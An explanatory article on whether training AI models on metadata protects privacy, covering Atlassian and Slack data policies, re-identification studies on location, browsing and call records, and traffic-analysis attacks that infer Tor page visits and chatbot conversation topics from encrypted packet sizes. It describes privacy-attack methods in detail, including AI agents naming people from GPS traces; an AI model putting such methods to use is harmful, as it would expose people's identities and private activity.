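# Does training on metadata instead of content keep sensitive information out of AI models?

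## What do developers mean by "trained on metadata, not content"?

Metadata is information about a communication or an activity, such as who took part, when, how much data moved and to which address. Content is what a person wrote, said, read or uploaded. In a posted letter, the address and postmark are metadata and the page inside is content. Email providers, messaging services, office software and telephone networks hold large amounts of both.

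Many companies that hold such records now use them to train AI models. Training means adjusting the numbers inside a program until its output fits a large set of examples. A model that ranks search results is trained on past searches, and a model that spots intruders on a network is trained on past traffic. Customers reasonably ask whether their private information ends up inside the model. Developers often answer that the model learned only from metadata and therefore holds nothing sensitive.

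That answer combines a claim about the training data with a conclusion about the model. Whether the conclusion follows depends largely on what each developer counts as metadata, because developers write their own definitions. Atlassian and Slack, two large providers of workplace software, have published their definitions in enough detail to examine.

### Flow records, web addresses and missing names

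Telemetry is metadata that software or network equipment collects automatically about its own use, such as a count of clicks on a button. A common form on networks is the flow record, which summarizes a connection in one line. It gives the addresses and ports (numbered channels) at each end, the start time, the duration, and the number of bytes and packets (the small units in which networks carry data). The *Information Model for IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX)*, part of a standard from the IETF, the body that writes the internet's technical rules, lists source address and packet count among the typical attributes. An invented flow record for a home computer that connected to a server one night shows how much a single line can hold.

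| Field | Invented value | What someone holding the record can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Start time | Saturday, March 14, 2026, 02:13:07 | A person or a program was active in that home after 2 a.m. |
| Duration | 1,284 seconds | The connection lasted about 21 minutes |
| Source address and port | 192.0.2.17, port 51544 | Which internet connection it was; the provider can match it to a subscriber. The port tells almost nothing |
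| Destination address and port | 198.51.100.80, port 443 | Who runs the server, and sometimes which service it was. Port 443 points to encrypted web traffic |
| Volume, both directions | 3,412 packets, 4,096,220 bytes | Far too little for video; about right for reading or a text chat |

The line contains no word that anyone typed or read. But if the destination server only runs the chat service of an alcohol helpline, the record shows that someone in that household chatted with the helpline for 21 minutes in the middle of the night.

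Web addresses sit less comfortably on the metadata side. Take this invented one:

`https://library.example/search?q=early+signs+of+parkinsons&branch=northside&session=7f3a91`

The first part identifies the site, which is metadata on any definition. The word "search" shows what kind of page the person opened. The words after "q=" are what the person typed into the search box. They are content by the plain meaning of the word, though the server's log stores them in the same column as every other address. The branch gives a rough location. The session code doesn't name the visitor, but it links this search to everything else the visitor did in that session.

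That code brings in a second set of terms, which describe how closely data remains tied to people. De-identified data has had direct identifiers, such as names and email addresses, removed. The flow record above never contained a name, so a developer could call it de-identified without changing it, unless the developer counts the source address as an identifier. Pseudonymized data has a consistent substitute in place of each identifier. If a developer replaces 192.0.2.17 with "device 88" throughout a year of records, the address is gone, but all of that household's online activity in those records is still linked under one label. Anonymous data meets a much stricter standard, under which nobody can identify a person in it by any means reasonably likely to be used. Courts and regulators have had to work out what that phrase means in law. Developers also use the term aggregated data for records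 combined across many people or customers into totals or shared patterns.

These words are not interchangeable, and a promise to remove names and email addresses is a promise of de-identification only.

### What Atlassian counts as metadata

Atlassian makes Jira, where teams track tasks, and Confluence, where they write shared pages. Its AI assistant, Rovo, searches a company's Atlassian apps and answers questions about them. Before August 17, 2026, Atlassian used the kinds of customer data discussed here only to improve each customer's own service, according to its *Data contribution FAQs*. Since then, it has used the data to improve its products for all customers.

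Atlassian's public summary of the change, *Data practices built for responsible AI*, sorts the data into two classes. "In-app data" is content that users create, such as the titles and text of Confluence pages and the comments on Jira tasks. "Metadata" consists of "content attributes" and "common patterns", which Atlassian defines most fully in *What types of data does my organization contribute?*.

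Content attributes are statistics, numeric fields and "derivatives" of in-app data. Examples include the end date of a sprint (a fixed period of work), the number of points a team assigns to a task to estimate its size, a readability score for a Confluence page, a label such as "sales work item", and a score for how similar in meaning two pages are. Some of these are ordinary metadata. Others are measurements of content. Software has to process the text of two pages to score their similarity, and "sales work item" is a very short summary of what somebody wrote.

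Atlassian also counts "common patterns" as metadata. These are phrases, keywords and topics that it extracts from search queries and results, from prompts and responses in Rovo Chat, and from settings that customers define. Its examples include "vacation policy", "Recap team activity" and the custom task type "iOS bug". Atlassian classes these phrases as metadata because many customers typed the same ones, and it omits rare phrases that may be unique to one organization. By the ordinary distinction, they are still content, because people typed them, although the content has been filtered. Whether dropping rare data protects people is a separate question.

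The line between the classes is also unclear in places. A customer's name for a custom task type can count as metadata, while its name for a custom status or workflow counts as in-app data. Chat responses are a more practical problem because Rovo can use data from any app on a customer's site, according to Atlassian's *How Rovo customer data is handled* (2026), and so may restate part of a Confluence page. Phrases in that response are then candidates for common patterns even if the customer has kept its pages out of the program, although only phrases that other customers also use should pass the filter.

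Whether Atlassian classes data as metadata or content affects which customers can refuse to contribute it. Every customer can switch off the contribution of in-app data, which is on by default for the Free and Standard plans and off for Premium and Enterprise. Metadata contribution is on for all four plans, and only Enterprise customers can switch it off. Most paying customers therefore can't opt out of contributing a phrase from a chat if Atlassian classes it as metadata, though they could if it were classed as content. An Enterprise customer that moves to a cheaper plan gets 30 days' notice before Atlassian includes its metadata. Atlassian excludes government bodies, organizations under the US health-privacy law HIPAA and some financial firms, but includes schools and universities.

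Atlassian promises to de-identify and aggregate all of this before using it for other customers. On its public pages, it describes this as removing names and email addresses and applying unspecified "controls to prevent re-identification". Its data processing addendum is stricter. Atlassian (2026) defines the permitted data there as data that nobody could reasonably use to single out a person, infer information about them or otherwise link to them. Read literally, this rules out a nameless record from which a colleague could still recognize the person. The definition covers only individuals, so it does not protect the code name of an unannounced product. In the pool of common patterns, that name's protection depends on the rule about rare phrases.

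Deletion has a similar gap. A customer that opts out can expect Atlassian to remove its in-app data within 30 days and its content attributes within 90, and to retrain any models that learned from them. These commitments do not cover common patterns, which Atlassian may keep for up to seven years on the ground that they no longer belong to any one customer. Atlassian's *Understand data contribution* adds that a customer's choice of storage country cannot apply to these patterns. The FAQ gave the 90-day limit for "metadata" as a whole, which seems to include them.

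Anyone can read the definitions, and an administrator can see the settings. Under the addendum, a customer that signs a confidentiality agreement may request summaries of audit reports. If the summaries do not settle the matter, it may submit written questions once a year. It may have an on-site audit if those steps fall short or the law requires one, normally at 60 days' notice and at its own expense. The audit's findings may cover only information relevant to that customer, so an audit is much better suited to checking how one company's files are used than to checking a pool drawn from all customers' files. The public documentation does not give the number of customers that must share a phrase before it becomes "common", and it reports no test of a trained model.

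The kind of model matters too. Atlassian may use metadata to fine-tune (further train) existing open-source models on its own infrastructure, but it does not pass customer data to outside AI companies for training. On August 13, 2026, the help article with this information was still titled "Rovo and Atlassian Intelligence customer data is not used for AI model training", although one paragraph already allowed fine-tuning on metadata (Atlassian, 2026). By the next day, Atlassian had changed the title but not that paragraph.

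Atlassian has kept the policy since it took effect. It introduced a new version of its customer agreement on October 1, but the clause on customer data refers to the addendum, which is still dated August (Atlassian, 2026). ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to contracts, compared the old and new agreements and found additions about "usage-based" products but none about data.

### What Slack promises about its predictive models

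Slack, Salesforce's workplace messaging service, has made a stronger promise about a narrower set of models. In May 2024, people claimed online that Slack was training its AI product on customers' internal messages, according to ITPro's *Slack refutes claims that customer data is used to train AI models*. The claims were wrong about the generative product, which ran on other companies' language models, but they had a basis in Slack's own text. Slack had stated in an earlier version of its *Privacy Principles* that its systems analyze customer data, such as messages and files, to develop AI models, and it did not distinguish generative models from others.

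Slack replied on May 17, 2024, according to Stanford University IT's *Slack's Data Privacy* (2024), though the copy of the reply on Slack's site is now dated April 2025. In the reply, Slack (2025) said that its predictive models, which recommend channels and emoji and rank search results, use "de-identified, aggregate data", do not access the content of messages, and could not "learn, memorise or be able to reproduce" customer data of any kind.

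Slack's equivalent of metadata is a set of "carefully derived numerical features", such as the time of the last message in a channel, the number of interactions between two colleagues, and the number of words that a channel's name shares with the names of the user's other channels. For search, the model receives features such as the number of words in a query, but not the query itself. These features are much closer to metadata in the ordinary sense than Atlassian's common patterns.

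Some metadata is still derived from content. To suggest an emoji, Slack may use an outside model that was not trained on Slack messages to classify a message's sentiment. Slack's own model then considers only how often people in that workspace attach a given emoji to messages with that sentiment. Channel recommendations can work the same way, with an outside model scoring how similar two topics are and Slack's model receiving the score. So an outside model processes the text, but the Slack model that serves all customers learns from the resulting numbers.

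This design probably explains why Slack's documents appear to contradict each other. Slack's contract terms (2024) have customers authorize access to their data "to train models", and its privacy principles mention analysis of messages and files. Yet Slack's help page states that its global predictive models are trained only on usage, workspace and account information, not on customer data. All of these can be true if numbers computed from a message no longer count as customer data. Channel recommendations are harder to explain this way. The help page lists no customer data behind them, but it classes a channel as customer data, and the blog post gives overlap in channel names as an input. Either Slack has changed the feature or it does not regard a word count as use of the name.

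The wording has also moved. A copy of Slack's *Privacy Principles* with a 2026 copyright notice, on the company's US military site, differs from the text of Slack after the 2024 dispute in several respects:

- The company used to promise that its models could not "learn, memorize, or be able to reproduce" customer data. The promise now covers only reproduction.
- The older text had it that "Slack can't access the underlying content" during development. Now "Slack employees" cannot.
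- A flat statement that Slack does not develop generative models with customer data now stands beside an exception for customers who give opt-in consent.

The narrower promise is more credible because every useful model learns something from its data, so Slack could never have literally kept a guarantee that a model cannot learn. But a model that "could not reproduce" its training data could still reveal that a particular record was in it, or reflect one team's habits in its recommendations. Slack partly fills this gap in its current *AI Principles* with an assurance that nobody can link a model's outputs to a specific customer.

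Customers are included by default, but any customer, on any plan, can opt out by email without losing features. An outsider can compare the documents and read a table of which data each feature uses. Slack's pages do not include a full list of the numerical features or the result of any test that tried to extract customer data from a trained model, so outsiders have to trust the company's promise about reproduction.

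### Mislabeled content, revealing metadata and models that retain their data

A claim to have trained only on metadata can be wrong because the "metadata" contains content or is derived from it. The search words in the library address and Atlassian's common patterns are both examples. The phrases that get through Atlassian's filter may be harmless, but that would be because of the filter, not because they are metadata. Checking for this problem requires looking at the fields in the training data and tracing how the developer produced each one.

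A developer can also label everything correctly and still hold sensitive data, since metadata may identify people or disclose what they were doing. The flow record from the helpline is sensitive even though it contains no content. Slack's count of interactions between two colleagues is clearly metadata, but a table of such counts for a whole company would show who works closely with whom and, over time, who has stopped talking to whom. Checking that the data contains no message text would miss this problem. A more useful test is to try to re-identify people, or infer content, from the records themselves.

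The third failure occurs in the model. Models sometimes memorize specific training records as well as learning general patterns, and a user may be able to extract those records or establish that they were in the training set. Whether this happens depends on the type of model and how the developer trained it, so the only way to find out is to test the finished model.

The privacy of a dataset and the privacy of a model trained on it are therefore separate properties. If a firm records every employee's working hours and trains a model that ends up holding only the average for the whole firm, the dataset is sensitive but the model is close to harmless. A harmless dataset cannot by itself produce a leaking model, because a developer computes the model from the data and the computation cannot add facts about a person that the data lacked. (A fine-tuned model is a partial exception, since it also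 carries whatever its original makers trained it on.) But data can look harmless and still be sensitive. If a generative model outputs a pseudonymized record showing "device 88" online at 2:13 a.m. on March 14, it discloses something to anyone who already knows whose device was online then.

A company can restrict a training set to a few engineers and delete it on a schedule, while the model built from it may answer queries from millions of users. Deleting a record from the dataset does not change a model already trained on it, so Atlassian's commitment to retrain models after an opt-out is stronger than a commitment only to delete the data.

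Atlassian's public promises are about what goes into training. The company says it removes names, combines records and drops rare phrases. Slack makes a similar promise about training data and another about what its models can output. An auditor with full access to Atlassian's training data could confirm all its promises about metadata without learning whether a model fine-tuned on that data repeats any of it.

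## Can people be identified from times, places, calls and browsing records alone?

Atlassian and Slack both say they de-identify the records their shared models learn from. Whether this protects anyone depends on what information remains in the records. A phone's locations on a Tuesday morning and a Saturday night may match only one person in a large population, and someone who knows from another source where that person was at those times can tell whose record it is. Linking a nameless record to the person it describes is called re-identification.

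Identifying someone takes a record that fits only one person, plus outside information that connects the record to a name. Most published studies measure only how many records are unique. A figure of 95 percent from this field is therefore usually the share of people whose records are unique in a dataset, not the share anyone has named.

### How many facts it takes

Researchers measure information in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that splits the remaining candidates in half. Halving a million people 20 times leaves about one person (2 to the power of 20 is 1,048,576), so picking one person out of a million takes about 20 bits. A fact that cuts the candidates from N people to M people supplies log₂(N/M) bits, so a fact true of one person in a thousand supplies about 10 bits.

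A few times and places can be enough to identify someone. Suppose a phone company has a million customers and records which antenna each phone used in each hour. If an antenna serves about a thousand phones between 8 and 9 on a Tuesday morning, anyone who knows that a particular woman was nearby then can narrow the million customers to about a thousand. Suppose a second sighting of her, at an unrelated time and place, also fits one customer in a thousand. Together, the two sightings supply about 20 bits of information. On average, only one other customer would fit both by coincidence, and a third unrelated sighting would almost certainly rule that customer out.

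Real sightings give overlapping information, so their bits can't simply be added together. A woman who was near an antenna at 8 on Tuesday because she lives there will probably be there at 8 on Wednesday, and so will her neighbors. The table shows four sightings of her, with invented figures.

| What someone knows about the woman | Customers who still fit | Bits added |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000,000 | |
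| Tuesday, 8–9 a.m., antenna near her home | 1,000 | 10.0 |
| Wednesday, 8–9 a.m., same antenna | 800 | 0.3 |
| Tuesday, 2–3 p.m., antenna near her office | 40 | 4.3 |
| Saturday, 9–10 p.m., antenna in a seaside town | 1 | 5.3 |

Her two mornings at home and her afternoon at work supply fewer than 15 bits of information, which leaves 40 people she could be. If these facts were unrelated, they would supply about 30 bits, far more than needed to identify her, but neighbors keep similar hours and some of them work in the same district. Her Saturday trip to the coast then identifies her, since none of the other 39 went there that night.

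Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, used real call records to show how overlap in where and when people are active affects how many of them are unique. They built a statistical model of how people move between antennas, and its results closely matched the uniqueness they had measured. The model overestimated how many people were unique when they replaced each person's usual places with antennas drawn at random from the whole network, or spread activity evenly over the week.

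### Phone locations

The best-known result in this field comes from *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues. As Farzanehfar and colleagues summarize it, four points, each a place and time at which someone was, were enough to single out 95 percent of the 1.5 million people in a mobile-phone dataset. To measure uniqueness, researchers draw a few points at random from one person's location record. The person is unique if no one else's record contains all of those points.

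Critics replied that such figures come from datasets that are too small, because more people should share any given set of points in a bigger crowd. Khaled El Emam and colleagues estimated that four points would single out only about 1 percent of people in a dataset of some 20 million. The share may fall more slowly than that, because picking one person out of 60 million takes about 26 bits of information, only six more than picking one out of a million.

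Farzanehfar and colleagues tested the criticism on three months of call records from a million people, with locations accurate to about a square kilometer and times to the hour. Two points singled out 69 percent of people, three points 93 percent and four points 98 percent. Three points had singled out 98 percent in a sample of 100,000, so a tenfold increase in size lowered the share by five percentage points. El Emam's method, which assumes that every record is either unique or identical to exactly one other, greatly underestimated the risk on the same data. From a sample of 200,000 people, it predicted that two points would single out 30 percent of the million, but the measured figure was about 70 percent.

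In their model, four points single out 93 percent of people in a population of 60 million, but the model was fitted to a single dataset. The lower limit they could prove, assuming people's traces are independent of one another, is only 22 percent with four points and 87 percent with five. Across 63 combinations of model inputs for a population of 20 million, the four-point figure averaged 88 percent and fell as low as 43 percent. Even the lowest of these figures is far too high to call the records anonymous just because there are so many of them.

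A newer study used a dataset that its publishers had tried harder to protect. YJMob100K covers 75 days of movement by 100,000 people in Japan, with real dates and coordinates replaced by positions on an unlabeled calendar and grid. In *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2025) identified the city as Nagoya by comparing the crowding on the grid with public population figures. The pattern of working days and public holidays fitted only one starting date, September 15, 2019, and the quietest day was the day Typhoon Hagibis struck.

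With places and dates restored, one point singled out 13 percent of people, two points 97 percent and three points nearly everyone. When the researchers allowed for vaguer knowledge of the time, two points still isolated a single person in roughly 75 to 90 percent of trials. About 68 percent of people had a combination of home and work locations that nobody else in the data shared, and adding one more place they regularly visited raised the figure to 91 percent. These percentages are higher than those for the million callers partly because this dataset covers a tenth as many people, so they are weak evidence about a national dataset. Mishra and colleagues chose not to link any trace to a person.

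A developer might also remove the pseudonyms, so that no ID links one person's trips. Ströbl and Kapp (2025), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of GPS Trip Data to Trajectory-User Linking Attacks*, measured how much of a person's travel someone could reassemble from GPS trips without user IDs, given four known points. They scored the result from 0 to 1, where a high score means finding most of a person's trips and few of anyone else's. The protection varied widely, with a median score of 0.72 in one dataset and 0.28 in the other. Among the most exposed quarter of people in the first dataset, the four points led on average to a group of 19 trips that included about 18 of the person's 21.

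### Browsing histories

A record that is unique one week can be useless for finding the same person the next. Bird, Segall and Lopatka (2020), in *Replication*, measured both how unique browsing records were and how well they could be used to find the same person again, with about 52,000 Firefox users who had agreed to share their browsing with Mozilla, the browser's maker. The study collected data for a week in the summer of 2019, paused for a week and then collected data for another. The researchers reduced each history to a list of sites visited or not visited, dropping the times and number of visits and the full web addresses, which can themselves contain content.

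Of the 48,919 distinct browsing profiles, 99 percent belonged to only one user each. The 2012 study being replicated, by Łukasz Olejnik and colleagues, had similarly found that 94 percent of some 380,000 histories were unique. In the replication, more than 90 percent of distinct profiles were unique even when they included only the 100 most popular sites.

Bird and colleagues then took the 19,263 users who had visited more than 50 sites and tried to match each user's first week with the same user's later week, by picking the later record with the most similar set of sites. With the top 100 sites, the match was right less than 10 percent of the time, although nearly all the profiles were unique. With 10,000 sites, it was right about half the time. In a smaller pool of 1,766 people who had visited more than 150 sites, it was right about 80 percent of the time. Replacing sites with 281 subject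 categories, such as an advertiser might use, left 97 percent of profiles unique but cut the success rate to 8 percent for users with more than 50 sites.

The gap exists because people's habits shift. Someone who swaps one popular site for another has a new profile, which may be as unusual as the old one but no help in recognizing them. A profile identifies a person over time only if it is both unusual and stable, and a long list of obscure sites is much more likely to be both than a short list of famous ones.

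The success rate also depends on the size of the pool. It rose by roughly ten percentage points when the pool was ten times smaller, and the researchers declined to extrapolate to millions of users. But their matching method was deliberately simple, and a company with visit times and internet addresses could do better. Many companies could try. Alphabet, Google's parent, received requests from 9,823 of the 10,000 most visited sites in the study, and Facebook from 7,348, though the researchers stressed that this shows the companies were able to track people, not that they did. Regulators later penalized the antivirus company Avast for selling browsing records.

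The study matched each browser's records from one week to its records from another, which didn't reveal anyone's name. But if a user logs in to a site under their own name in one week, a correct match links that name to their browsing in the other week.

### Telephone records

Call records are easier to connect to names because directories and websites list phone numbers. After the 2013 revelations about the US National Security Agency's mass collection of call records, officials defended the program by saying it gathered only metadata. Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John Mitchell of Stanford University tested that defense in *Evaluating the Privacy Properties of Telephone Metadata* (2016). More than 800 volunteers installed an Android app that copied the numbers, times and lengths of their past calls and texts, according to Stanford News' *Stanford computer scientists show telephone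 metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information* (2016). The records covered more than 250,000 calls and 1.2 million texts. The app also collected details from the volunteers' Facebook accounts, which the researchers could use to check their inferences.

The researchers first identified who was at the other end. They found names for 82 percent of the phone numbers they looked up using Yelp, Google Places, Facebook, web searches and a commercial database, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Metadata* (2016). In an earlier account of the project, *MetaPhone: The Sensitivity of Telephone Metadata* (2014), Mayer and Mutchler had used only Yelp and Google Places and identified 18 percent of 33,688 numbers. Much of the difference comes from the outside sources and how thoroughly the researchers searched them.

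Researchers could infer intimate details about some volunteers from the names of the businesses in their call records. One volunteer had long calls with cardiologists, received calls from a pharmacy and called the reporting line for a device that monitors irregular heartbeat. The researchers inferred a heart arrhythmia, and public information confirmed it. Another had contacted neurology practices, a specialty pharmacy and a hotline for a drug that treats only relapsing multiple sclerosis. The researchers chose not to ask this volunteer about the condition, so the inference remains unconfirmed. These two cases stood out, but of the 546 participants in the 2014 analysis, 57 percent had at least one call with a health service and 8 percent with a mental health or family service. When the researchers guessed people's religion from the faith whose organizations they called most, they were right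 for 11 of 15 people, which is too small a sample to support a general rate.

The researchers inferred whether volunteers were in a relationship, and with whom, with accuracies above 50 percent. Accuracy just over 50 percent would mean little for the yes-or-no question, but it would be high for picking one partner out of all of a person's contacts. The researchers also inferred the right home city for 57 percent of volunteers by assuming that most of the businesses a person calls are close to home.

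The researchers already knew who their volunteers were, so the experiment shows how much can be learned about a known person from the records. A developer who replaces every phone number with a code prevents anyone without the key from looking the numbers up in a directory. A developer who leaves the numbers in plain form would find it hard to defend a claim that the data is anonymous.

### Matching a record to a name

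A record can be unique without revealing whose it is. To identify the person, an attacker needs an outside source that names them and shares some facts with the record. The standard example is the Netflix Prize, for which Netflix published film ratings without customers' names. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov identified customers by comparing the ratings with signed reviews on the film site IMDb. This method couldn't identify customers who never posted on IMDb, even though their ratings were just as unusual. Similarly, *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* recounts how people could trace celebrities' rides in New York taxi records by comparing the records with press photographs that showed the cab's ID. That method couldn't trace passengers whom nobody photographed.

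So the risk depends heavily on who has the records. A colleague who remembers two places where a person was doesn't need a database to identify them. A company that trains models on its own customers' activity often already has the outside source, because its account system links each customer code to a name and billing address. The objection is strongest when the records are held by a stranger who knows nothing about the people in them, and public registers have weakened it even in that case.

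In 2007, John Krumm tested whether a stranger could identify drivers from their GPS data. He inferred the homes of 172 drivers from two weeks of data and looked up the addresses in a free online phone directory, which gave him the right name for about 5 percent of the drivers. The rate was low in large part because the directory had no listing for 43 percent of the addresses that the drivers themselves reported.

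In *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) repeated the exercise with AI agents, programs built on language models that search the web and evaluate what they find without human help. The 43 volunteers, all in Switzerland, gave their real home and work addresses. The researchers generated three weeks of artificial GPS traces around those addresses and gave the agents only the traces and access to public sources. The agents named 19 people and were right about 18 of them. An average attempt cost $2.24 and took 17 minutes.

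Outside data still limited how many people could be identified. After searching by hand, the researchers judged that public sources were enough to name only 25 of the 43. The agents identified 18 of those 25, and they did better with people who appeared in a public residential register. Of the 16 people who could not be identified even by household, the agents correctly gave up on 14 but named the wrong person in one case, which is a different kind of harm from a correct identification.

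The overall rate of 42 percent can't be assumed to hold for other datasets, because the sample was small, the register coverage was Swiss, and the traces were artificial, with invented leisure stops. Real GPS data may be noisier, which would make addresses harder to find, but it would also include the clubs and restaurants that people actually visit. Thees and colleagues still linked coordinates to names in a large minority of cases, using data that resembled what brokers sell. Journalists documented one commercial dataset with more than 50 billion location points from 12 million US phones.

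The studies differ in how far they went toward a name:

| Study | What the researchers matched | Names found |
|---|---|---|
| De Montjoye and colleagues (2013) | Nothing; they counted unique traces | None |
| Farzanehfar and colleagues | Nothing; they counted unique traces | None |
| Mishra and colleagues | The whole dataset to a city and a calendar | None, by choice |
| Ströbl and Kapp | A person's trips to one another | None |
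| Bird and colleagues | One week of browsing to another week | None |
| Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell (2016) | Phone numbers to directories and websites | 82% of the numbers they looked up, businesses included |
| Krumm (2007) | Home locations to a phone directory | About 5% of 172 drivers |
| Thees and colleagues | Home and work locations to public sources | 18 of 43 people |

The much-discussed paper *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, February 2026) does not belong in this table because it tested content, not metadata. It used language models to find the people behind pseudonymous accounts, and its agents correctly identified 226 of 338 users of the forum Hacker News, with about one wrong name for every nine right ones. The agents worked from summaries of the users' own comments and stories, after the researchers had removed direct identifiers.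 In another test, they worked from interview transcripts and apparently identified 9 of 33 scientists. These results show that text can still identify people after names are removed, but they are not evidence that the same method would work on logs of times, volumes or locations.

The paper is indirectly relevant to metadata because it shows what matching costs. For years, unique but nameless records were protected mainly because connecting them to people took a skilled investigator hours of work. Lermen and colleagues paid between $1 and $4 per profile, about the same as the Swiss experiment with location traces. A developer who judged in 2020 that nobody would bother to match its usage records to public sources did so when matching cost much more per person.

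## Can timing, packet sizes and web addresses reveal what was said or read?

A household's internet provider knows whose traffic it carries but usually can't see the content, because most websites and chatbot services encrypt what they send. A company could train a model on the provider's records and truthfully say that they contain nothing anyone wrote or read. But researchers have recovered some of the content of encrypted messages from their size, order and timing, a practice known as content inference. Web addresses and page titles reveal content more directly, because they often contain words that someone wrote or read.

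### What encryption leaves visible

Most websites and apps protect their traffic with Transport Layer Security (TLS), which scrambles data so that only the two ends of a connection can read it. TLS does little to hide the size of that data. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) explains that modern encryption schemes produce an encrypted message as long as the original plus a small constant. Anyone who carries the traffic, such as an internet provider or the operator of a café's Wi-Fi, can therefore record the time, direction and size of each message.

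These records correlate with content because content varies in size. A news article with six photographs arrives as a long run of large files, while a login page arrives as a short run of small ones. A page that is much the same for every visitor produces a similar pattern each time, and a program can learn to recognize it.

Chatbots also leak information through the way they send answers. A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and most services send each piece as soon as it is ready. If every word of "Money laundering is a crime" were sent separately, an observer would see five encrypted messages whose sizes differed by the same amounts as the word lengths. Many other sentences have words of the same lengths, so the sizes alone don't reveal the answer. But similar questions tend to get similar answers, and over a few hundred words the sizes and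 pauses can form a pattern typical of a topic.

To find such patterns, researchers train a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples to sort new cases into categories. They generate the traffic themselves, so they know which page or question produced each recording. Apart from those labels, the classifiers in these studies are models trained on metadata instead of content, and their purpose is to infer the content.

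### Rare topics and false alarms

When a classifier flags a conversation as being about a sensitive topic, the chance that it is right depends heavily on how rare the topic is. Suppose that 1 chatbot conversation in 10,000 concerns the topic, and that the classifier correctly flags 90 percent of those conversations and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. In a million conversations, it would flag 90 of the 100 that concern the topic and 9,999 of the 999,900 that don't. Less than 1 percent of its 10,089 flags would be right.

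| False-alarm rate | Sensitive conversations caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

Catching more of the sensitive conversations hardly helps. If a classifier caught all 100 with the same 1 percent false-alarm rate, only 1 percent of its alarms would be correct. Researchers call the share of alarms that are correct "precision" and the share of real cases caught "recall". High recall means little unless we also know the false-alarm rate and roughly how common the topic is.

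Low precision protects people less than it might seem to. A police force that questioned everyone flagged in the first row would question roughly 111 wrongly flagged people for each person it was looking for. An observer who watches the same person for months is also more likely to be right. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, two conversations in a row would both set off false alarms only once in 10,000 times if the errors were independent. They might not be, since someone who often asks innocent questions about tax law could trigger the same mistake repeatedly.

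### Recognizing web pages on Tor

Website fingerprinting means working out which page someone visited from the pattern of the traffic. Researchers usually test it on Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, because Tor removes most of the other clues. Tor passes each connection through three volunteer-run relays, so that no single relay has both the user's address and the site's. It also cuts the traffic into cells of about 512 bytes each, so the size of an individual cell reveals nothing, but an observer can still see the number of cells, their direction and their timing.

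Laboratory studies have reported high success rates for years, but critics say real browsing is much messier. In 2022, Giovanni Cherubin and colleagues tested the method on traffic from real Tor users and found it effective only when the observer was looking for a small set of sites.

*Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* (Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang, March 2026) reached a more worrying conclusion. The researchers ran a guard, the first of Tor's three relays, which sees a user's internet address but not the destination. They recorded the direction and timing of cells from real users, but did not store the users' addresses or try to find out where they went. This traffic served as a realistic background from which a classifier had to pick out visits by the researchers' own computers in Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom. Those computers loaded about a hundred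 chosen pages at least 200 times each. The dataset has more than 800,000 traces, each the record of one page load.

In the main test, the researchers trained classifiers on visits from Australia and tested them on visits from Canada, with ten background visits for every visit to a chosen page. The best classifier, which uses only the direction of the cells, detected 92 percent of the visits to chosen pages, and 96 percent of its detections were correct. Two newer classifiers that depend more on timing detected 3 percent and less than 1 percent, because the delays on the two networks differed. Both detected more than 95 percent after training on visits from both countries.

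A guard can separate pages that a user loads at the same time, which an internet provider can't easily do. When Shadbeh and colleagues simulated an observer who couldn't separate the pages, the best classifier's combined score for precision and recall fell only from 0.94 to 0.92.

An observer looking for visits to, say, a guide for protesters would find far fewer than one in every 11. When 1 visit in 101 was to a monitored page, the same classifier caught 90 percent of those visits and about 80 percent of its alarms were right, provided it had trained on 20,000 background visits. These figures imply that roughly 0.2 percent of background visits set off a false alarm. At that rate, if only 1 visit in 10,000 were to a monitored page, about 4 percent of the alarms would be right. The results are much stronger evidence that an observer can check whether a suspect visited one of a hundred pages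 than that anyone can search a whole network's traffic for rare visits.

The researchers acknowledge several limits. Their automated browsers loaded one page at a time and let it finish, which people don't always do. The study provides little evidence about pages that change with each visitor, which include most popular ones, though the researchers argue that many sensitive pages, such as whistleblowing sites, are static. They also discarded most of the connections recorded at the guard, including those that carried almost no data, and kept about 1 percent of the real users' connections in the main dataset. The classifiers detected fewer visits as pages changed. One that detected 95 percent of visits when new detected 58 percent six months later, and the one that declined least fell from 96 to 67 percent.

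The disagreement with the 2022 study is mainly about how an observer would train a model. Cherubin's team trained on real traffic at Tor's last relay, where only the site's name is visible, so all of a site's pages shared one label. Shadbeh and colleagues reply that an observer could visit the pages and label each one correctly. Their argument is persuasive, but they can't say which difference between the studies matters most, because the 2022 data is private.

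Tor has since adopted Conflux, which splits a page load across two routes to reduce congestion. This also hides part of each page load from a guard, although Conflux wasn't designed as a defense. The best classifier's combined score dropped from 0.94 to 0.38. The score recovered much of that loss when the researchers slowed the competing routes, because Tor prefers the faster one. With a delay of 128 milliseconds on the other guards, one classifier detected 88 percent of visits at a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent. Conflux doesn't protect against an internet provider, which carries both routes.

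### The topics of chatbot conversations

McDonald and Bar Or, of Microsoft, tested whether an observer could pick out chatbot conversations on one topic, the legality of money laundering. They sent 100 phrasings of the question 100 times each to 28 commercially available language models, and mixed in up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. Their classifiers received only the sizes and timings of the encrypted responses. They set aside 20 of the 100 phrasings for testing, so a classifier couldn't succeed by memorizing the response to a particular wording.

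Each classifier's score measured how well it ranked money-laundering conversations above the rest, with 100 percent for a perfect ranking and about 50 percent for guessing. The best classifier scored 97 percent or more on 17 of the 28 models, including models from OpenAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI. Scores were lower on Google's Gemini models, at 82 to 84 percent, and lowest on Amazon's Nova Lite, at 71 percent. Packet sizes alone were enough for most models.

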